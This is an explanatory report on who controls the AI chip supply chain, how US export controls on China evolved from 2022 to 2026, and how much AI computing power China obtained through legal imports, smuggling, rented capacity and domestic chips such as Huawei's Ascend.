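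The economic differences still matter, because Iran faced refusal in both markets. Russia was its only supplier of major arms in 2021–25, and Iran received 0.2 per cent of the Middle East's imports. Iran could not build a modern fighter to replace the imports it lacked, but it could build drones and missiles. George and colleagues report that Iran's arms exports, though small, grew almost fivefold between 2016–20 and 2021–25, and that 73 per cent of them went to Russia, the world's third-largest arms exporter.

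## Who controls the supply of AI chips, and how has that control been used?

AI chips are more like fighter jets than drones, because a new manufacturer has to spend years and tens of billions of dollars before it can sell a competitive product. It also depends on machines that only one or two companies make. No country makes the best chips alone. American companies design most of them, Taiwan manufactures them, South Korea supplies most of their memory, and Dutch and Japanese firms build machines the factories need. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to control what China gets from all of these countries.

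### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chip factories use light to print circuits on silicon wafers, a process called lithography. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, which fit more transistors on a chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), and it has not shipped any to China. These machines focus the light with mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Chinese factories use ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can also make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer in several steps, but this costs more and spoils more chips.

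The shares in this table are rough figures for 2025.

| Step | Main suppliers | Home governments | What makes entry hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML (all EUV machines); Nikon also makes DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan | Decades of research; very few makers of key parts |
| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Each machine must fit a factory's exact process |
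| Chip design | Nvidia (well over half of AI chip sales), AMD, Google | United States | Software that customers already use |
| Fabrication | TSMC (about 70 per cent of contract chipmaking), Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Cost of factories; skill learned in production |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix (more than half), Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Stacking memory chips with few defects |
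| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google (about 60 per cent together) | United States | Cost of chips, buildings and power |

TSMC's share of contract chipmaking covers all kinds of chips, so it understates the company's position in AI chips. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from idling. Only three companies have made this memory in large quantities, and two of them are South Korean.

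Nvidia's software protects its position as much as its chips do. Programmers have written AI code for its CUDA system for many years, and a customer who changes supplier has to rewrite and test much of that code. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that large Chinese technology companies still depend heavily on CUDA for training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to train its next main model on Huawei chips in 2027.

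Cloud services are the hardest step to restrict, because any company that can buy chips can rent them out. Lithography is the easiest, and ASML's influence continues after it delivers a machine. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but that Chinese factories' output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. This continuing dependence makes a lithography machine more like a reactor that needs regular fuel than an enrichment plant.

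### How American rules reach foreign factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, claims authority over many goods that never enter the United States. Its main tool is the foreign direct product rule. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that under this rule, a product made entirely abroad, with no American content, can still need an American licence if its maker used American technology, design software or equipment. A Chinese company that designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC is therefore subject to American rules, because TSMC's factories use American machines.

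A separate rule covers foreign products when American parts make up at least 25 per cent of the product, or 10 per cent if it is going to a sanctioned country. These are the normal thresholds, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*. In December 2024 BIS removed the minimum for some chipmaking equipment. A single American chip was then enough to bring a foreign machine under the rule if it was going to certain Chinese buyers, and BIS told exporters to presume that every machine contained one. Mondaq concludes that the change affected virtually all chipmaking equipment in the world.

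The United States can punish a foreign company that ignores these rules by cutting off its supply of American parts and software. This is a serious threat even to ASML, which gets its EUV light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego. But enforcement still depends on allied governments, because their customs officers see the shipments and their courts have power over the companies. In October 2022 BIS also barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories, but this did not prevent Dutch engineers from repairing Dutch machines there.

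At first only the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment, so Dutch and Japanese companies could fill orders that American ones had to refuse. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own restrictions in 2023. That October BIS extended its equipment controls, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The December 2024 rules exempted Dutch and Japanese equipment makers, whose governments already had similar controls, but not South Korean ones.

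The United States has a more direct hold on South Korea because Samsung and SK hynix both have large factories in China that use American equipment. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025) reports that on 31 December 2025 these factories lost their standing permission to receive this equipment. BIS expected about 1,000 extra licence applications a year as a result. Each application gives BIS a chance to slow or refuse the factories' supplies.

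Taiwan matters because TSMC could make advanced chips for a Chinese company without knowing who the real customer was. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) placed new checks on chip factories and on the companies that package and test finished chips. A factory must now presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless BIS trusts the designer or specific evidence shows that the chip is something else. Later that year, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to its own export control list.

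### A regulator without a cartel

The governments of the countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment come close to a cartel on EUV machines. None of them allows China to buy the machines, but only the Netherlands has any to export. Their separate national rules on older equipment overlap, but they have no common list like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's and no agreement to consult one another before approving a sale that another has refused. The Wassenaar Arrangement can't easily provide such a list or agreement, because it works by consensus and Russia is a member.

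The United States acts more like Gheorghe's market regulator. It uses its control of parts and software to hold other suppliers to limits that it has largely chosen. The disputed Match Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, illustrates this role. The Senate version would give American officials 150 days, and up to 90 more in some circumstances, to negotiate matching restrictions with allies. If they failed, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on the allies' companies (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

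The Dutch government wants to decide each licence itself and has lobbied against the bill. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister told parliament the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". ASML earned 29.1 per cent of its revenue in China in 2025 and expected about 20 per cent in 2026, so the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of a policy made in Washington. IO+ reports a further complaint, that the United States wants to restrict Dutch machines while American companies still sell some AI chips to China. Those sales make it hard for the United States to hold a cartel of suppliers together.

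### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2026

The first American controls, issued on 7 October 2022, restricted the advanced chips China could buy and the equipment it could use to make its own. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best products but had slower connections.

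In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, the agency closed this gap by dropping the test of connection speed. Its main measure became total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also began to measure performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area, to stop designers from avoiding its export limit by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones. BIS extended licensing to 43 countries to make it harder to send chips to China through third countries. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, for Chinese customers.

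A few days before leaving office, the Biden administration went much further with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required licences for advanced chips worldwide and put countries into three groups. Close allies had almost free access, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes had none. Dozens of others, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced national limits on total computing power, though approved companies could import more. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares this system to the Allies' rationing of goods in the First World War. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced closed models.

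The AI Diffusion Rule was the broadest attempt to use the concentration of chip supply to limit AI capability itself, in friendly states as well as adversaries. American companies and partner governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The restrictions aimed at China stayed in place.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 has the same total processing performance as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that the sale would not take factory capacity from American customers and that the buyer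 had adequate security, and an independent US laboratory had to test the chips. The payment gave the government a financial interest in sales it was supposed to judge on security grounds.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia told investors in November 2026 it had stopped selling licensed H200s. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in the three months to October from less advanced chips sold to China and the surrounding region.

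### Chips that China rents

None of these rules clearly stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. After the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there served Chinese customers.

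BIS released a rule to stop this on 16 November 2026. The rule was due to take effect when the Federal Register published it, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms happened on 19 November, although ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) said it took effect immediately. The rule also formally repealed most of the framework of January 2025, including its control on model weights.

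Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely than usual to pass them on. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. A second licence requirement applies to data centres anywhere that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), this requirement can also cover chips a data centre already owns if the operator starts using them for such customers. Operators already serving such customers had 90 days to get a licence.

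The 12 million limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832). At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, those chips would need about two years to do as much computing as outside researchers estimate was used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough chips to run models and train small ones. They could apparently also rent from several data centres, but a training run is hard to divide between sites that are not linked, and BIS counts linked sites as one.

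A chip exporter must find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't say, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, so Chinese shopping and social media companies may still have access for those uses.

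BIS also says that some of these rentals were already illegal. The 2023 rule restricted chips exported "for an entity" based in China, and the agency now says this always included chips in other countries that a Chinese company mainly used remotely. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) ridicules that claim, since the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting and companies had built data centres assuming it was legal. If BIS pursues old contracts, foreign operators may become more cautious about Chinese customers and about relying on American chips.

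### What Congress may add

By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, but none of the three was law yet. One was a softer version of the Match Act, which would require ASML and other companies to get American permission to service restricted machines instead of banning the work.

The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. As introduced in the House, it also gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licences by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). A president who wanted the sale could veto that resolution, so Congress would usually need a two-thirds majority in both houses. A president would find it harder to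 trade away a statutory ban than a BIS rule.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or check that the buyer still has them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents the American chip industry, opposed the bill in March, saying it would impose "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips (SIA, 2026). Nvidia has since said it will require many foreign cloud companies to use Nvidia software that can track chips for government audits. That weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, though it doesn't show that the software would stop a determined smuggler.

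The bill's text also allows regular inspections instead of tracking. In a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that the committee's version calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which would give an owner time to move or return chips. Nuclear inspectors make some unannounced visits for this reason.

### Sell to the rival or withhold?

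Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the United States benefits when his company sells more chips in China. He says the sales pay for American research, keep Chinese developers using CUDA, and deny Huawei revenue it could use to improve its own chips. ASML's finance chief similarly says the Match Act would speed up China's development of competing lithography machines. Both companies profit from the sales they defend, but the earlier economic models support part of their reasoning, since buyers who can't import have more reason to produce at home.

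Opponents of selling chips to China argue that it can use them straight away. Computing power is scarce, and a developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Some of those models may have military or intelligence uses. Opponents therefore argue that selling chips to slow China's chip industry gives its AI industry the computing power it needs most.

American chip sales would probably slow Huawei and SMIC less than Huang's argument implies. The Chinese government has subsidised its chip industry since long before 2022, and in 2025 it discouraged large companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed. It seems to want its own industry whether or not imports are available. American sales could still delay that industry by taking its most demanding customers.

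A supplier's influence also depends on what it supplies. Once Nvidia has sold a chip, the buyer can use it for years, even if the United States later stops all exports. Future sales and software updates give the seller some influence, but less than ASML gets from maintaining its machines. Renting computing power leaves the buyer most dependent, because the owner can switch it off the same day. The November rule therefore restricts the form of supply that the United States could most easily withdraw. However, a Chinese company that has finished training a model on rented chips keeps the weights, so even an immediate cut-off may come too late.

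A government that wanted to keep China dependent would have more reason to allow servicing of older machines than sales of H200s. American policy in early 2026 was closer to the opposite. Chip sales could be approved case by case, while senators proposed banning much of the servicing. The December bills would partly reverse this by banning Blackwell sales and allowing licensed repairs.

### Supplying partners

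The United States also wants other countries to build their AI systems with American technology. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support export packages that combine chips, data centres, models and applications, with help from government lenders. Like Atoms for Peace, the programme offers technology to countries that might otherwise turn to a rival, in this case China. Switching suppliers would be expensive for a country that has built its data centres around Nvidia's chips and American cloud services.

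US policy on AI chip exports has moved from general limits to negotiated access, as in the case of the United Arab Emirates. The January 2025 rule would have set a national limit for the country. In July 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it was easing controls for the country, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. Holland & Knight report that transactions involving only certain preapproved organisations no longer need individual licences, while other transactions still do. The United States can therefore supply a partner and still choose which companies get the chips.

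These exports spread the ability to train and run AI models but not the ability to make chips, so chip supply remains concentrated. The seller also has to trust its partners to keep Chinese customers out, or check that they do, which becomes harder as it supplies more data centres.

### China's control of rare earths

China also controls a chokepoint, because it refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electric motors, weapons and some chipmaking equipment. Many countries have the ores, but refining them pollutes and earns thin profits, and Chinese companies do it more cheaply than anyone else. Like uranium conversion, rare earth refining is an inexpensive step that other industries can't do without.

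In April 2025, after the United States raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Some car factories in other countries soon ran short and stopped production. In May the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restrictions in July after the two governments agreed to ease their controls on each other.

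On 9 October 2025 China announced much wider rules modelled on the American ones. A product made outside China would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of its value, far below the usual American threshold of 25 per cent. Exports for making advanced chips would have faced case-by-case review. Ten days earlier, BIS had extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule* (2025) reports that the United States agreed to suspend this rule from 10 November as part of a trade deal with China. In return, China suspended its October rules but kept its April ones. The American suspension was due to end in November 2026, but PolicyRisk reports that BIS extended it to 10 January 2027.

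A supplier with a chokepoint may hesitate to use it against a country that has one of its own. In November 2026 Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, according to ETV Bharat. The rule on remote access still came out on the day he left to meet President Xi, so the fear of retaliation does not prevent every new control.

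China's threat also gives its customers a reason to find other suppliers, just as American chip controls give China one. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. New refineries and magnet factories will take years to replace Chinese supplies, but they don't require anything as difficult to copy as an EUV machine.

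## How much computing power has China obtained despite the controls?

Chinese companies can get AI computing power by buying the chips that the United States allows, smuggling the ones it doesn't, renting chips in other countries, or using chips made in China. Together these routes had given them about 14 per cent of the world's supply by early 2026, but the estimates for smuggling and renting are very uncertain.

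AI chips differ so much in computing power that researchers usually convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. An H20, for example, has about 15 per cent of an H100's speed, so the 1.5 million H20s that China bought come to about 224,000 H100e. The measure leaves out memory and software, so it understates the usefulness of the H20, whose fast memory suits it to running trained models. It probably overstates the usefulness of Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software makes less use of their speed.

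ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated each route separately in April 2026.

| Route | Estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales by Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | Simulation from known cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and outside estimates |
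| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation from known data centres |
| Total | 2.84 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum of the four |

The range for the total is probably too wide. It matches the sum of the four low figures and the sum of the four high ones, but the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a range of roughly 2.2 to 4 million.

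A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the computing that Chinese models need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. This is only weak confirmation, since its author admits that the method involves more "vibes-based guessing". The Chinese government's own figure for the end of 2025 was 1.59 million petaflops, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. If the government counts 16-bit operations, of which an H100 performs 0.989 petaflops, its figure equals 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it counts 8-bit operations, its figure equals only about 0.8 million H100e.

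### Licensed chips, approved and delivered

Nearly half of China's legally imported computing power came from the H20, and another quarter from the H800. The H200 sales that President Trump allowed in December 2025 could have added much more.

In November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records. Mathur (2026) reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that between December 2025 and May 2026 Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868 (26 per cent). An H200 counts as one H100e and AMD's MI325X as slightly more. The approved chips therefore have nearly twice the total computing power of all China's earlier legal imports.

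Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The Pentagon lists all four as companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approved chips.

Few of these chips seem to have reached China. Outlook India reports that about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 by May, but none had received any. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. The records Mathur describes still list orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China. Nobody has published the number delivered, so the best estimate for legal imports remains close to ChinaTalk's 460,000.

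### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Using this estimate instead of ChinaTalk's would raise China's total to about 3 million H100e.

Epoch AI estimated smuggling from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. Its middle guess is that a quarter of smuggled chips are detected, so each known chip represents four, but the share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

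Epoch AI also estimated sales at the Chinese end by multiplying the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. This gave 700,000 H100e, with an even wider range. Journalists could find dealers fairly easily because selling these chips is not illegal in China.

Two cases make up 89 per cent of the alleged total. In the larger one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China, but other passages suggest they think at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when this case became public, so one more large case could change the estimates again.

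Earlier estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used that figure as its starting point, and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS model for its estimate of resales.

Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the servers may have contained no AI chips, and others may already be in the list of known cases, so this figure should not be added to the total.

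### Megaspeed's missing chips

The second large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. The other 50,000, most of them apparently Blackwell chips, would amount to about 111,000 H100e.

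Megaspeed's customers include Chinese companies, and serving them was generally legal before the rule of November 2026. Megaspeed is also alleged to have sent chips to China. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) says only that the company is suspected of this, and Megaspeed has said that it complies with American export controls. The missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not check. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

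Whatever happened to the chips, the case shows that the American government could find out little after a sale. Exporters did not generally need a licence to send these chips to Singapore or Malaysia until November 2026, so BIS had no applications to refuse or licence conditions to enforce. The only count came from Nvidia, which earns money from the sales. Inspections don't always stop smuggling either. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a visit by Nvidia staff, but Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips in it as smuggled.

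BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, without proving the case in court. Singh reports that the commerce secretary faced criticism because his department had not listed the company by November 2026.

The missing chips may affect the estimate of China's total computing power less than the breakdown of that total by route. If they are in another Southeast Asian data centre, Chinese customers may be renting them.

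### Capacity rented abroad

The Institute for Progress, a Washington research centre, forecasts that China will have about 1 million H100e of rented capacity in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the study, gives China's total as 4.6 million in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. Renting would therefore supply 22 per cent of the total in 2026 and 32 per cent in 2027, close to the quarter and the third that Singh attributes to the institute. The institute urged Washington in the study to restrict renting, so its forecast for 2027 presumably doesn't account for the November rule.

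That month, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* lowered the newsletter's estimate of the rented share of China's computing power from more than a third to about a fifth. The change reflects both a new model and growth in other routes to computing power. Rented chips make up about a third, or 1.2 million H100e, of the chips that China can use to train its most advanced models. If those 1.2 million are included in the rented fifth, China's total must be at least 6 million H100e, well above the Institute for Progress's figure.

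Rented capacity is hard to count because cloud companies don't disclose their Chinese customers. The four largest American providers declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies. The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's April estimate was one site in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle operates for ByteDance. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100e were available for anyone to rent at the end of 2025, which is a very loose upper limit on how much China was renting.

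In April ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use distant data centres for large training runs, because of delays in sending data. Those delays matter less if the data is already at the site, since most communication during training is between chips in the same building. By November ChinaTalk counted rented clusters among the most useful that Chinese developers had. It cited an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers must have rented or smuggled those chips, but his analysis doesn't show which.

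### Chips made in China

Huawei supplies most of China's domestic AI computing power. ChinaTalk attributes about 700,000 of the 904,000 domestic H100 equivalents (H100e) to Huawei's Ascend chips. Alibaba and the chip designers Cambricon and Hygon follow, with about 70,000, 44,000 and 27,000 H100e.

Estimates of Huawei's output have varied widely. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) gave a forecast of only 200,000 Ascend chips for 2025, while SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* predicted that Huawei could make millions in a year before running short of memory. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026.

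Those 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100e, about the same as the American chips that BIS had approved for China by May. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e, so Huawei's share is

0.88 ÷ 23 = 3.8 per cent of Nvidia's.

The Institute for Progress estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, as cited by Feith in a paper for the Hudson Institute. At about 2.5 H100e each, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

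The chips are also weaker. Huawei's best, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, though its memory is about as fast. Huawei tries to compensate by linking more chips together. It plans systems of 8,192 chips for late 2026 and 15,488 for late 2027, while Nvidia's standard system has 72. But Huawei can't connect thousands of chips at full speed, so performance depends heavily on how well its software divides the work. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

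### The limits on Chinese production

High-bandwidth memory is currently the main limit on Huawei's chip production. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory in late 2024, shortly before American restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that few of the chips Huawei produces that year will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

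| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Many earlier "Chinese-made" chips also contained foreign processors. According to Epoch AI, Huawei used an intermediary to buy about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC in 2024. The domestic total therefore overstates what China could make if the controls worked perfectly. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

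Fabrication is the other main limit. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chips will use. SMIC also has trouble making large chips. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. For illustration, Epoch AI assumes that 70 per cent of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. At that defect rate, only 18 per cent of chips measuring 665 square millimetres would work, but 35 per cent of those measuring 400 would. Huawei reduced the size of its processors by about this much between the 910C and the 950, probably to waste fewer of them.

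Better lithography machines would ease this limit, but Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced machines until after 2030. Until then, it expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process, which TSMC has used since 2020. In *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee similarly predicted that China could probably not make its own chips "for years to come" without foreign tools. But he was arguing for a bill to restrict those tools, and SMIC already makes advanced chips with the foreign machines it has.

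Huawei plans to get around the lithography controls by stacking layers of circuits, so that more transistors fit in the same area. It has begun with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and intends to use the method in its AI chips from 2030. Most of the machines for bonding the layers are not subject to export controls. But Nvidia expects to stack layers made with a denser process in 2028, so Huawei may improve its chips without catching up.

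### Did the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

*Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the American controls a "failure" that had fuelled Huawei's rise. But Huawei's work on alternatives to Nvidia's technology, like China's chip subsidies, began before the controls on AI chips. Huawei released its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software in 2018, a year before the United States blacklisted the company and four years before it restricted AI chips.

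The controls brought Huawei customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's main source of new AI computing power, measured by rated speed, after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025. Huawei expected its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). The Chinese government's pressure on companies to buy less from Nvidia also contributed to Huawei's gains.

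Extra demand could not raise Huawei's chip output much in 2026, because the company was short of memory rather than orders. The American controls helped cause that shortage, and they also keep SMIC from buying better machines. So far the controls have probably reduced Huawei's output more than the extra demand has increased it. The demand could help Huawei more later, because it can spend the revenue on research and fix the software faults that Chinese developers will find when they have to use its chips. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to be much larger by 2028, and Huawei may then be better able to use what it has learned.

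The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that extra effort would not close the gap soon. It assumes that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's computing output would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent by 2027. Epoch AI's later estimate for 2025 matches the 800,000 figure, so Huawei did much better than most forecasters expected but still fell further behind Nvidia.

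### China's total against the American total

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If the American share was the same at the end of 2025, the United States had about 0.72 × 20 = 14.4 million H100e. How that compares with China's total depends on which of China's routes to computing power one counts.

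| Chips counted for China | Million H100e | American total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1.36 | 10.6 |
| Smuggled chips as well | 1.82 | 7.9 |
| Rented capacity as well | 2.84 | 5.1 |

With ChinaTalk's full range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, the last multiple could be from 8 to 3. Smuggling and renting together roughly halved the American advantage. The American figure covers only chips in the United States, not those that American companies own elsewhere.

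The figures for late 2026 are rougher. Adding Nvidia's expected output for the year to the 20 million gives 43 million H100e, before counting other companies' chips. An American share of 72 per cent would be 31 million, five to seven times China's 4.6 to 6 million. China's supply has therefore grown quickly, but the ratio of American to Chinese computing power has not clearly fallen, and the absolute gap has roughly doubled, from about 12 million H100e to at least 25 million.

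Other comparisons give very different results. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Global Times, 2026) quotes a Chinese academician who put China at 21 per cent of world computing capacity and the United States at 46 per cent, only about twice China's share. He seems to have included ordinary computing as well as AI chips. The Institute for Progress gives the United States a sixteenfold lead in computing power for training. Training a large model requires many good chips in one place, and China has fewer such sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

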